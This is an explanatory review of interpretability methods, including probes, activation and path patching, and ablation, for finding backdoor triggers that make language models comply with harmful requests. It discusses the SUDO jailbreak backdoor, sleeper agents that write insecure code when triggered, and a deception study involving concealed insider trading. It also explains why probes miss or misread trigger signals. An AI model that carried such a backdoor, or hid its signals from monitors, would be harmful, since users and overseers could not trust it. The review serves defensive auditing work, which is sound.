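*Non-significant p-values?* explains that converting the results of a logistic regression to probabilities introduces an interaction even when the model contains none. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, shows that some interactions survive any change of scale that preserves the order of the values. The simplest example is a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. A trigger that made a model more compliant on harmful requests and less compliant on harmless ones would produce such an interaction, but a real gate doesn't have to behave that way.

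If the answer depends on the scale, researchers need a reason to prefer one. Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are a roughly linear function of that stream. A component can therefore add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but its effect on a probability varies. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If the logit interaction is zero, the simplest explanation is that no component combines information about the trigger with information about harm or refusal.

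This reasoning is only approximate because the model rescales the final vector by its overall size before computing the logits. The same addition to that vector can therefore change the logits by different amounts on different prompts, so a small interaction is weak evidence of a gate. Measuring the interaction for non-trigger words would show how large it can get by chance.

A uniform push is still a working backdoor because it turns refusals into compliance, but finding it requires searching for different components, those that raise the scores of compliant words. A researcher who measured only probabilities might see that patching these components changes the answers only to harmful requests, and wrongly conclude that they detect harm or disable refusal. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can measure each component's patching effect in logits for harmful and harmless requests and subtract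 one from the other.

### Control prompts

Deleting the trigger to make a control prompt moves every later token to an earlier position, including the formatting tokens just before the answer. The two runs then differ in length as well as content, so a researcher can no longer match them position by position.

**A neutral word** in the trigger's place solves the alignment problem if it has the same number of tokens, but it has effects of its own. In Kulumba and colleagues' study of the French backdoor, the median logit difference between French and English words was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. When the researchers replaced the trigger with common English words instead of random noise, the median fell to −2.4, presumably because English words make an English continuation more likely. Changing the control therefore increases the trigger's apparent effect from about 6 to about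 8.

**A fake trigger** is another rare, out-of-place word or phrase. It controls for the strangeness of the real trigger, which a common word can't do. A word like "xylophone" is strange at the end of a request, and the model may respond to the strangeness. For each language, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one in total tokens and in tokens per word, using several to average out the quirks of any one phrase.

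The researcher must check that a fake trigger leaves the behaviour unchanged. Tan and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with prompts that had no added word, so their models may have learned to respond to any odd final word, not one in particular. If many candidate fake triggers also make the model say "Sure", the real trigger is broader than a single word.

**A scrambled trigger** keeps the same tokens but changes their order. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger usually still worked when its three words were rearranged. Four of the five rearrangements worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time, so they are poor controls. Shuffling the individual tokens across word boundaries did break the trigger. The model then preferred French on 12% of prompts, against 98% with the trigger intact, and the median logit difference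 fell to −0.5, close to its value without any trigger. This control has limited use for the compliance gate because its trigger is a single word, which has no word order to change and, if common, may be a single token.

A common trigger word can appear in control prompts by accident. Tan and colleagues used "make" as one of their triggers, and it appears in many ordinary requests. When they trained models on only a few triggered examples, the rate of "Sure" on supposedly untriggered prompts varied more for "make" than for rarer triggers. They don't explain why, but some of those prompts may have already contained the word. An auditor should check the control prompts for the trigger anywhere in the text. Prompts that contain it in the middle of a sentence can be used to test separately whether its position matters.

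**An explicit instruction** produces the same behaviour without the trigger. For a language-switching backdoor, this can be a request to translate, which *LLM Forensics* uses to screen out internal features that respond to instructions in general. Lasnier and colleagues similarly used passages already in French to make the model continue in French. For the compliance gate, it could be an instruction to begin every answer with "Sure". Components active under both the instruction and the trigger probably help produce the behaviour, while those active only under the trigger are more likely to detect it.

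This comparison is harder to set up for harmful requests, because a safety-trained model may refuse despite the instruction. The researcher should then use only the prompts on which the instruction and the trigger produce the same opening. Even on these prompts, the responses may differ later if the instruction produces only "Sure" and the trigger produces a full answer.

### Measuring the first word

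Researchers still have to choose $m$, and each choice captures a different part of the process from trigger to harmful answer. The option that takes the least compute is the difference between the logits of "Sure" and a refusal opening, measured just before the answer begins, which needs only one pass through the model. It covers how the model reads the trigger, passes the signal forward and raises or lowers the relevant logits, but not what the model writes after the first word. Because it changes smoothly, it can register a component that contributes a small part of the effect.

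Probabilities can hide components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's comparisons, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the patched run, so a head that suppressed the name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. They found one such head when they measured logit difference but missed it when they measured probability. Probabilities can also hide components that promote refusal when a researcher patches an untriggered harmful run, because "Sure" already has a probability near zero there. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, also finds that logits are better at revealing components that demote an option, but reports both measures because they give complementary information.

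Logit differences can produce false positives. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model tends to even out its logits. On an untriggered harmful request, the refusal opening starts far ahead of "Sure", so this damage shrinks the gap and looks like a move toward compliance. Plotting the two logits separately helps catch this, because a real move toward compliance should raise "Sure" or lower the refusal words without disturbing unrelated words.

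The choice of words to compare in the logit difference is another difficulty. Many refusals begin with "I", but so do answers such as "I can help with that". Answers to harmless requests often don't naturally begin with "Sure". A model asked for the capital of France would normally begin with "The" or "Paris". If the trigger makes it begin with "Sure" instead, the logit difference rises even though the model would have answered anyway.

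Longer lists of openings help with both problems. Kulumba and colleagues averaged the logits over sets of French and English words, which gives an unlikely word as much weight as a likely one. The refusal score that Weng and colleagues used avoids this because it is the log ratio of the two lists' total probabilities. But no list can cover every way to begin a helpful answer, so for the harmless cells it may be better to compare refusal openings with all other words combined.

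### Measuring the whole answer

To see past the first word, a researcher can take a fixed answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. Longer answers are almost always less likely than shorter ones, so the usual measure is the average log probability per token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Subtracting the same average for a refusal gives a compliance score for the whole answer.

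This measure can dilute the trigger's effect by averaging it over many tokens. Suppose the trigger raises the log probability of the first token by 6 and has no effect on the other 199 tokens of an answer. The average then rises by only 0.03. The backdoor experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their best method for finding the poisoned training examples scored 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they measured the logit of the answer token. It scored 0.48 when they averaged over the whole response, and did no better than random selection when they averaged over only the explanation.

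An average over the explanation is sometimes the right choice. Li and colleagues also corrupted the explanations in some training examples, and for one method this average found those examples much better than a measure based on the answer token, scoring 0.60 against 0.24. The best measure covers the behaviour in question. For the gate, this means scoring the first few tokens separately from the rest. The score for the tokens after a forced "Sure" also gives a continuous version of the forced-word test.

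Lasnier and colleagues used both kinds of measure. They ranked heads by their effect on the first token of the continuation, then ablated the top ones and measured perplexity, which rises as the average log probability falls. Ablation clearly raised perplexity for German, but not for French in the two larger models, so a head's effect on the first token did not reliably predict its effect on the whole text. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to the large amount of French in the training data, which makes French a default for these models.

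The source of the fixed answer can also bias the measurement. Answers that the model wrote in triggered runs will on average be more likely with the trigger than without it, even if the trigger changes only trivial details of wording. Before dividing by length, the average difference in log probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions, which is never negative. Answers from another source, such as a different model without the backdoor, avoid this bias.

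Neither measure shows what the model would write. To find out, the researcher has to let it generate an answer and have a person or another model judge the result. The full answer also shows whether the model continues after "Sure" at all. For GPT-3.5, a first-word measure would show the gate fully open, but judges would find almost no harmful content in the answers.

Judging answers is slow and usually gives a yes-or-no result, so it suits a final check better than a search through hundreds of heads. If a refusal depends on ten heads and patching any one of them moves the model a tenth of the way to compliance, the judge may label all ten patched answers as refusals and miss the effect of every head. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploration and accept discrete ones for confirming a proposed circuit.

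The four-cell design also requires a judge that labels whether the model did what the user asked, with separate labels for a refusal and for an answer that stops after "Sure". Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each response only as safe or unsafe. With those labels, responses to harmless requests would almost always count as safe, whether or not the model complied. The unsafe rate in both harmless cells would then be close to zero, and the interaction would reduce to the trigger's effect on harmful requests, with no control for a uniform push.

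## What can probes show?

Once researchers have a set of matched prompts, the easiest way to study the model's internals is to train a probe to predict some property of a prompt from the model's activations. For the compliance gate, the property could be whether the prompt contains the trigger, whether the request is harmful, or whether the model will refuse. Training a probe doesn't change the model or require it to generate answers.

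### How researchers train a probe

Researchers pick a layer and a token position, usually the last token of the prompt. They run the model on triggered and control prompts, save the residual-stream vector $h$ at that point, and label each vector 1 for triggered or 0 for control. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $\hat{y}$, the predicted probability that the trigger is present, matches the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then measure accuracy on new prompts and repeat the process at other layers.

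Testing on new prompts is essential because, with thousands of numbers per vector and only a few hundred prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, called selectivity, helps show whether the result reflects the activations or just the flexibility of the probe. Barez and colleagues also advise using simple probes where possible, because a complex one may itself compute the property from other information in the vector.

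A simpler method needs no training. Researchers average the vectors for each group and subtract:

$$d = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{triggered}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{control}].$$

The score of a new prompt is $h \cdot d$. The refusal direction is a difference in means of this kind.

A trained probe and the difference in means can give very different directions. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to one coordinate of the vector and 3 to another. Between prompts, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the second varies with the topic and has a standard deviation of 10. A trained probe would rely almost entirely on the first coordinate and classify nearly every prompt correctly. The difference in means points mostly along the second coordinate, where the shift is larger, and would classify only about 57% of prompts correctly if the variation is normal and independent. Neither result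 shows which coordinate affects the model's answer.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen control prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Probes on a jailbreak backdoor

Yu and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of backdoor. In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request makes the model comply. In another, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of an ordinary request makes it refuse. In the third, inserted sentences make the model misclassify news stories.

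At each layer, the researchers trained two nonlinear probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. Its kernel allowed that boundary to curve. The other was a small neural network (MLP) with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. From layer 1 onward, both probes classified 90 to 100% of test prompts correctly, in both models and for all three backdoors.

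The researchers also tested each probe on layers other than its own. Probes from layer 3 onward were nearly 100% accurate on neighbouring layers. In the case they highlight, the probes from layers after the 17th all worked well on each other's layers. They conclude that the model refines the backdoor signal from layer to layer until it reaches a common form that drives the output.

These results are weak evidence about a compliance gate. The trigger was in every prompt of one group and none of the other, so a probe could succeed only by detecting the extra text. One of the news examples has lines from *Romeo and Juliet* before and after a sports report, which almost any classifier would detect. The high accuracy in the earliest layers also fits this explanation, because a single attention head can copy information about an unusual word to the last position long before the model has computed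 its answer.

The block of probe transfer after layer 17 could also appear without a refined backdoor signal. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a trace from an early layer can persist. A probe will transfer between two layers as long as the trace is similar in both, even if no later component uses it.

The jailbreak results hint that the probes were not tracking compliance. The Llama model complied with about 76% of triggered prompts and the Qwen model with about 79%, and neither complied with any control prompts. If there were as many triggered prompts as control prompts, a perfect predictor of compliance would match the trigger labels only about 88 or 89% of the time. The probes matched them at least 90% of the time, so they probably flagged some prompts that the model went on to refuse.

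### Separating the gate from the word

The most direct control is to test the probe on prompts that contain a fake trigger. If it flags those too, it responds to odd words in general. Yu and colleagues report no such test, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how much one can matter. The study examined probes for a different attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads.

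Under the standard evaluation, these probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier without access to the model reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about text lengths and position in the conversation. In applications included in their training data, the probes flagged a median of 80% of matching conversations without the injection, and 98% of harmless messages formatted like an injection. Adding both kinds of harmless examples and some unformatted attacks to the training data cut these false alarm rates to 17% and 11%.

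Each kind of example mostly fixed the probes' errors on that kind. When Kale and Vishwanath added only the injection-free conversations, the probes still flagged 89% of the harmless look-alikes. A researcher training a probe for the gate would likewise need both control prompts with fake triggers and ordinary prompts with no added word.

A successful probe may simply be recognising the trigger word. If several words activate the same backdoor, researchers can rule this out by training the probe on some of them and testing it on the rest. If the probe still works, it has found something the words have in common. This test suits researchers who plant their own backdoors better than auditors, who may know of only one trigger.

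Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They computed a difference-in-means direction from one backdoor and applied it to others with different triggers and behaviours. The direction transferred poorly, with an overall AUROC between 0.47 and 0.67 across six models. It might have transferred better if only the trigger had changed.

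Researchers can also run the same prompts through the unpoisoned model, which can represent the trigger word but has no gate. If a new probe trained on that model's activations separates the prompts equally well, high probe accuracy in the poisoned model is not evidence of a gate.

If the trigger works by hiding a request's harmfulness, a harm probe's score should fall after the trigger, but this prediction is useful only if the probe responds to harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar ones. A simple classifier based on short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

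Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. Rephrasing these prompts mostly fixed the errors, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful requests are typically worded. Triggered and control runs use the same request, so its wording can't explain a drop in the score between them. But the added trigger word could lower such a probe's score without changing how the model represents harm.

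### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known backdoor probes already included some of these controls. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to hide dangerous behaviour. The main model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from just two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They then projected the middle-layer, last-token activations of other prompts onto this direction. The projections separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

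The probe could not have learned the trigger from its training texts, because neither contained it. The direction also didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it wasn't just detecting the date. The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. The direction therefore tracked the combination of trigger and coding request, as a probe for the compliance gate should track the combination of trigger and harmful request.

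The probes' performance depended only partly on the question's meaning. Some questions with obvious factual answers gave an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggered coding prompts differed so strongly from untriggered ones that many directions picked up the difference. At about 45% of the model's depth, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The researchers warned that it could be an artifact of how they had planted the backdoor. That is less of a problem for compliance gates because they also come from fine-tuning.

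The method has worked less well on other planted backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated it with 50 yes-or-no questions on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and each model's overall AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67. On jailbreak backdoors, the closest match to a compliance gate, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The models, backdoors and training methods all differed from Anthropic's, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

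For one of the other backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.11. The direction separated the prompts well, but it gave the triggered ones lower scores. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have flagged the wrong prompts as dangerous.

Researchers have also applied probes to deception that nobody deliberately built into the model. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. Kale and Vishwanath note that a deception probe from this research also fires on conversations about deception in which the model responds honestly.

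### When a probe misses the signal

A probe can also fail to detect a signal that the model uses. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on 30 sentence pairs to distinguish French from English at every layer of Gaperon-8B. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. When English text was followed by the French trigger, they assigned French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26. The probability rose back to about 1 only at the last layer.

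The trigger's signal was present all along. When the researchers replaced the vector at the last position with one from a control run, at any layer, the switch to French disappeared. The probes missed it because a linear probe responds to only one direction. If the trigger adds a vector $u$ to the stream and $u$ is perpendicular to the probe's weights $w$, then

$$w \cdot (h + u) = w \cdot h,$$

and the probe's output stays the same however large $u$ is.

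Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. To check this, they computed that direction at each layer as the average difference between the French and English versions of the 30 sentences. The individual differences agreed well enough to define a direction only at layers 0 to 5. At layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, they disagreed so much that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The claim of orthogonality is therefore tentative, but the evidence that the probes missed a causally important signal is solid.

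The training examples may explain the miss more simply. In ordinary French text, both the words already read and the words to come are French, so the probes may have learned to identify the language of the input. A triggered prompt is mostly English, so such probes would be correct to label it English. Kulumba and colleagues report that shallow nonlinear probes for language also missed the signal, which fits this explanation.

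A search for the compliance gate could have the same problem. A refusal probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests might still predict refusal after the trigger, even though a signal in another direction was already leading the model to comply. The trigger would then appear to promote compliant words directly, near the output, even if it had acted many layers earlier.

### From presence to use

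A probe with good controls can show that information about the trigger, or about the coming answer, is present at a particular layer and position, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple or, as with Gaperon, trained on the wrong contrast. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses. A reasonable place to start intervening on the gate would be the earliest layer where a probe can distinguish the real trigger from fake ones.

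Amnesic probing is one way to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. It removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how the behaviour changes. If removing that direction in a triggered run restores refusal, and removing a random direction doesn't, something along the probe's direction probably helps the gate work. If the model still complies, the same information may be stored elsewhere, so the result doesn't prove the information is unused.

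A direction can be good at detecting a trigger or at controlling the behavior without being good at both, as was true of the individual features in *LLM Forensics*. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. A direction derived from yes-or-no questions separated triggered from untriggered prompts about as well as chance. Yet adding it to the activations on untriggered prompts produced the wrong label every time, while subtracting it on triggered prompts cut the attack success rate by only about 4%. Because there are only two labels, a large addition may simply force one of them, so producing the wrong label every time doesn't show that the backdoor normally works through this direction.

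## How does activation patching trace the gate through layers and heads?

Activation patching replaces a whole activation with the one the same model produced on a matched prompt. Unlike amnesic probing, which can test only directions that a probe has already found, it lets a researcher search the network for the gate without guessing how the model represents it.

### Copying an activation between runs

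The method takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations: the residual stream at every layer and position, and the output of every attention head and MLP.
2. Run it on the matched control prompt and save the same activations.
3. Run the control prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the triggered run.

The researcher measures the output of each pass, for instance as the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of a refusal opening, and calculates

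$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{control}}}{m_{\text{triggered}} - m_{\text{control}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and a recovery of 1 (or 100%) means it had as much effect as the trigger itself. In Gaperon-8B, the median logit difference between French and English words is +5.5 with the French trigger and −2.4 with common English words in its place. If copying one component's activation raised the difference from −2.4 to +2.5, recovery would be 4.9 divided by 7.9, or 62%. The researcher repeats the third pass for each component and averages the results over many pairs of prompts.

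Copying can also go the other way, from the control run into the triggered run. Patching into the control run tests whether a component can restore the backdoored behaviour, while patching into the triggered run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, using logic gates to illustrate. Suppose two heads carry the trigger's signal to the place where the answer forms.

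| | Copy one head into the control run | Copy one head into the triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| **Either head is enough** | The model complies | Nothing changes, because the other head still works |
| **Both heads are needed** | Nothing changes, because the other head is still missing | The model refuses |

A researcher who patched in only one direction could miss both heads. Real models contain redundancy of the kind in the first row. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name in the John-and-Mary sentences only after the usual heads have been knocked out. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, such backups typically make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so the original head still shows an effect, but one much smaller than its actual contribution.

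The two directions also differ in how much of a circuit they reveal. A late component's output reflects everything it received from earlier components, so copying that output into the control run can restore the whole behaviour without patching anything upstream. A successful patch of this kind shows that the signal passes through that component, but not how it got there.

### From layers to paths

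A 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, each acting at every token position, so researchers usually start by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. Each patch transfers everything the model has computed at that point, so its effect is large and easy to see. This maps where the trigger's signal is at each layer. Researchers then patch individual heads and MLPs in the layers where the map changes, since those components probably moved or transformed the signal.

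Patching a head shows that it matters but not which later components use its output. An early head might raise the score of "Sure" directly or by changing what a later head attends to, and an ordinary patch gives the same result in both cases. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, distinguishes these cases by sending the changed output to only one receiver, such as a particular later head or the logits, while every other component still gets the original.

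Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backward from the answer. They first looked for heads whose direct path to the logits affected the choice of name, and found the three name-copying heads in the last few layers. They then investigated what determines where those heads attend. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at earlier ones, and copies values from the positions that match best. By patching paths into the queries of the name-copying heads, they found four earlier heads that steer those heads' attention away from the repeated name. They continued in this way and assembled a circuit of 26 heads.

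Their version of the method treats MLPs as part of the path between two heads and does not test them separately. A search for the compliance gate would have to test MLPs separately, because they produce most of the refusal signal in ordinary safety-trained models.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a general test. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly carry a behaviour, replaces the activations on every other path with those from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is complete, the output should not change. The paper applied this test to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. The standard explanation of these heads accounted for only 28% of their effect, and adding some neglected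 paths through first-layer heads raised the figure to 49%. Induction was already one of the best-understood mechanisms in transformers, so a plausible explanation of how a trigger reaches the answer could easily leave out half of the route.

### The French trigger in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues' study of the French trigger in Gaperon-8B is the most complete application of activation patching to a backdoor. They appended the nine-token trigger to 100 English passages. For the control runs, they replaced the vectors representing those nine tokens with random noise, using five noise samples per passage. The last trigger token is also the last token of the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from that position.

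To find where the model reads the trigger, the researchers first copied the residual stream at the last position from the triggered run into the control run, one layer at a time. Recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers, rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, and then levelled off. The last position therefore receives most of the relevant information about the other eight tokens in roughly layers 3 to 7.

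They then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, all 128 effects fell to nearly zero, so the effects depend on the order of the tokens and not just on the presence of odd Latin fragments. The attention weights are consistent with this, since the last position in these layers attended most to the later trigger tokens but spread its attention out when the trigger was scrambled.

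Ten heads in Gaperon could matter more or less as a group than their individual scores suggest, because patching effects don't always add up. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring MLPs at once in GPT-2 XL had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching them separately, so components that appear weak individually may have a strong effect together.

Between the early heads and the last layer, hardly any component contributed positively. Copying a single middle-layer MLP's output into the control run moved the model away from French by 5 to 20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the copied output and the noisy activations around it. Their explanation is plausible because a signal that stays in the residual stream needs no contribution from the middle layers, but an MLP that actually suppressed the switch to French would produce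 the same numbers.

The exception is the attention in layer 17, with an average recovery of 22%. Its role remains unclear because recovery varied widely between passages, and neither removing that layer's attention output nor knocking out its heads one by one did much to stop the switch.

**Writing French.** The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, had a recovery of 62%, far more than any other component. This means that about 62% of the trigger's effect on the French and English scores passes through this MLP's output. It doesn't show that 62% of the backdoor is located there, because the MLP's output in the triggered run depends on everything the early heads have done. Kulumba and colleagues add the 22% from layer 17 to get 84% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But some of layer 17's effect may also pass through the last MLP, in which case the sum counts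 it twice.

A component this close to the output may also help produce French in general. *LLM Forensics* examined sparse features at layer 31 of the same model and warns that a feature there can appear important because it helps produce French, even when changing it does not control the backdoor. The equivalent for the compliance gate would be a late MLP that raises the score of "Sure" whenever the model is about to agree to something.

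Patching the last position's residual stream from a control run at any layer eliminates the switch to French. When common English words replaced the noise, the same patch removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the whole circuit runs through a single position.

The logits at the last position depend only on the final vector there, so replacing that vector is bound to remove the effect. The evidence therefore comes from the middle layers. After a replacement at layer 15, the heads in layers 16 to 31 could still have attended to the first eight trigger tokens and rebuilt the signal, but they did not.

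Another experiment complicates the claim that the model has finished reading the trigger by layer 7. The researchers blocked attention to the trigger's positions, starting with the last layers and working backward. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened gradually as the block extended back toward layer 17. Perhaps some heads around layer 17 attend to the trigger again, but only if the last position already carries the signal. That would explain both results, though nobody has tested it.

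Lasnier and colleagues compared real triggers with fake ones in the three Gaperon models and likewise found that the trigger's signal forms early, between 7.5 and 25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2 to 8 in the 8-billion-parameter model. But when they patched single heads throughout that model, three of the heads that stood out were in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that helped.

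Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all triggered prompts, and measured the log probability of the first word of a particular French continuation. Kulumba and colleagues copied activations from the same passage and measured average scores over sets of French and English words. They also patched the attention of every layer as a whole, but searched for individual heads only in the early layers. The claim that the signal forms early is well supported, but the list of heads that matter later depends on the method.

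### How the choice of control changes the map

Random noise is a convenient control because it needs no carefully matched prompt, but it never appears in a model's ordinary use. Kulumba and colleagues found that six of ten Gaperon outputs after noisy prompts were degenerate, with repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. The control run was supposed to represent ordinary English. If the noise makes the model malfunction instead, patching may partly measure how well a component repairs the damage.

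They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 passages, this time replacing the trigger tokens with random words from a list of 50 common ones, such as "the" and "of". At layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP, the results differed from those with noise by only about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, copying the residual stream at the last position gave a recovery of 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

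Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to a later step, in which heads in layers 4 to 7 combine the restored vector with information from the other trigger positions. Noise at those positions prevents the heads from doing this, but with ordinary words there, the heads work well enough for the restored vector to have an effect.

The researchers conclude that the circuit's structure does not depend on the type of control. That holds for the later stages, but the 47% suggests that much of the necessary information is already at the last position by layer 3, earlier than the noise-based curve implies. An auditor who used only noise might start looking for the trigger-reading heads a few layers too late.

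Zhang and Nanda had already found that noise can disrupt the components under study. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it an average attention weight of 0.58. When they swapped one name for another, these heads still worked, but attended to the other name. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that steer this attention then recovered only about half of the model's preference for the correct name, compared with all of it after a name swap.

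Patching for the compliance gate should use a fake trigger with the same number of tokens as the real one, which leaves the rest of the model working normally. The researcher could also repeat the search with a neutral word and treat any component found with only one of the two controls as uncertain.

### Attention heads in a jailbreak backdoor

The French trigger never has to overcome a refusal. Yu and colleagues applied a form of patching to a backdoor that must overcome one, their "SUDO" jailbreak in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They examined the attention heads directly, without first mapping layers and positions.

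For head $j$ in layer $i$, they averaged its output at the last token over a set of triggered prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_{ij}$. They then ran the model on prompts without the trigger, replaced that one head's output $a_{ij}$ with the average, and measured how much more likely the backdoored answer became. They call this the causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{ij}) = P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij} = \bar{a}_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

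Here $x$ is a prompt without the trigger, $y'$ is the answer from the matching poisoned example, and $|y'|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent turns the answer's probability into the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, if the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities 0.25 and 0.64, the mean is 0.40. If patching a head raises the first probability to 0.49, the mean becomes 0.56, so the effect is 0.16. The researchers averaged this effect over many prompts and ranked the heads by the result.

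Since the answer is fixed in advance, the model can score all its tokens in a single pass instead of generating them one at a time.

This score is an average over the whole answer, so a change in the first word hardly affects it, even if that word decides whether the model complies. The method may therefore favour heads that help write the answer over heads that turn off the refusal.

Yu and colleagues also state that averaging over triggered prompts leaves only activation patterns that come from the backdoor. Averaging removes what varies between the prompts but keeps everything they have in common. In the jailbreak case, all the prompts contain harmful requests and the model is about to answer most of them, so the average can include general information about harmful requests or the model's upcoming agreement, along with any signal specific to "SUDO".

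To check the ranking, the researchers set the outputs of the top heads to zero and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 256 triggered prompts.

| Heads ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B**, ASR | 75.8% | 60.9% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ASR | 78.9% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

In Llama, eight heads were enough to disable most of the backdoor. In Qwen, the first eight made almost no difference, and even 32 left the attack working on more than half the prompts.

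Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, is crude because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average after finding that zeroing gave noisy results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

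Damage alone probably doesn't explain the Llama result, though, because Yu and colleagues counted the attack as successful whenever the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A model reduced to gibberish would therefore have had an ASR near 100%. A rate of 3.5% means the model produced refusal phrases on almost every prompt. For Qwen, the same scoring makes the remaining 54.3% harder to interpret, since some of the answers counted as successes could be damaged text.

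The ablation experiment would be more convincing with two more comparisons. Yu and colleagues compare the ablated models only with the intact ones, so it is unclear how much ablating 32 other heads would have weakened the attack. They also don't report how often the ablated models refuse harmless requests. If ablation made the models refuse those too, the 32 heads would contribute to compliance in general.

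Several differences could explain Qwen's resistance. Its heads share keys and values in groups, which Yu and colleagues suggest may explain weaker results in their next experiment. Backup heads may also have taken over, or the backdoor may depend more on MLPs, which the fine-tuning also changed.

### Adding and subtracting the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues then combined the top 32 heads into one "backdoor vector" by summing their average outputs on triggered prompts:

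$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{top } 32} \bar{a}_{ij}.$$

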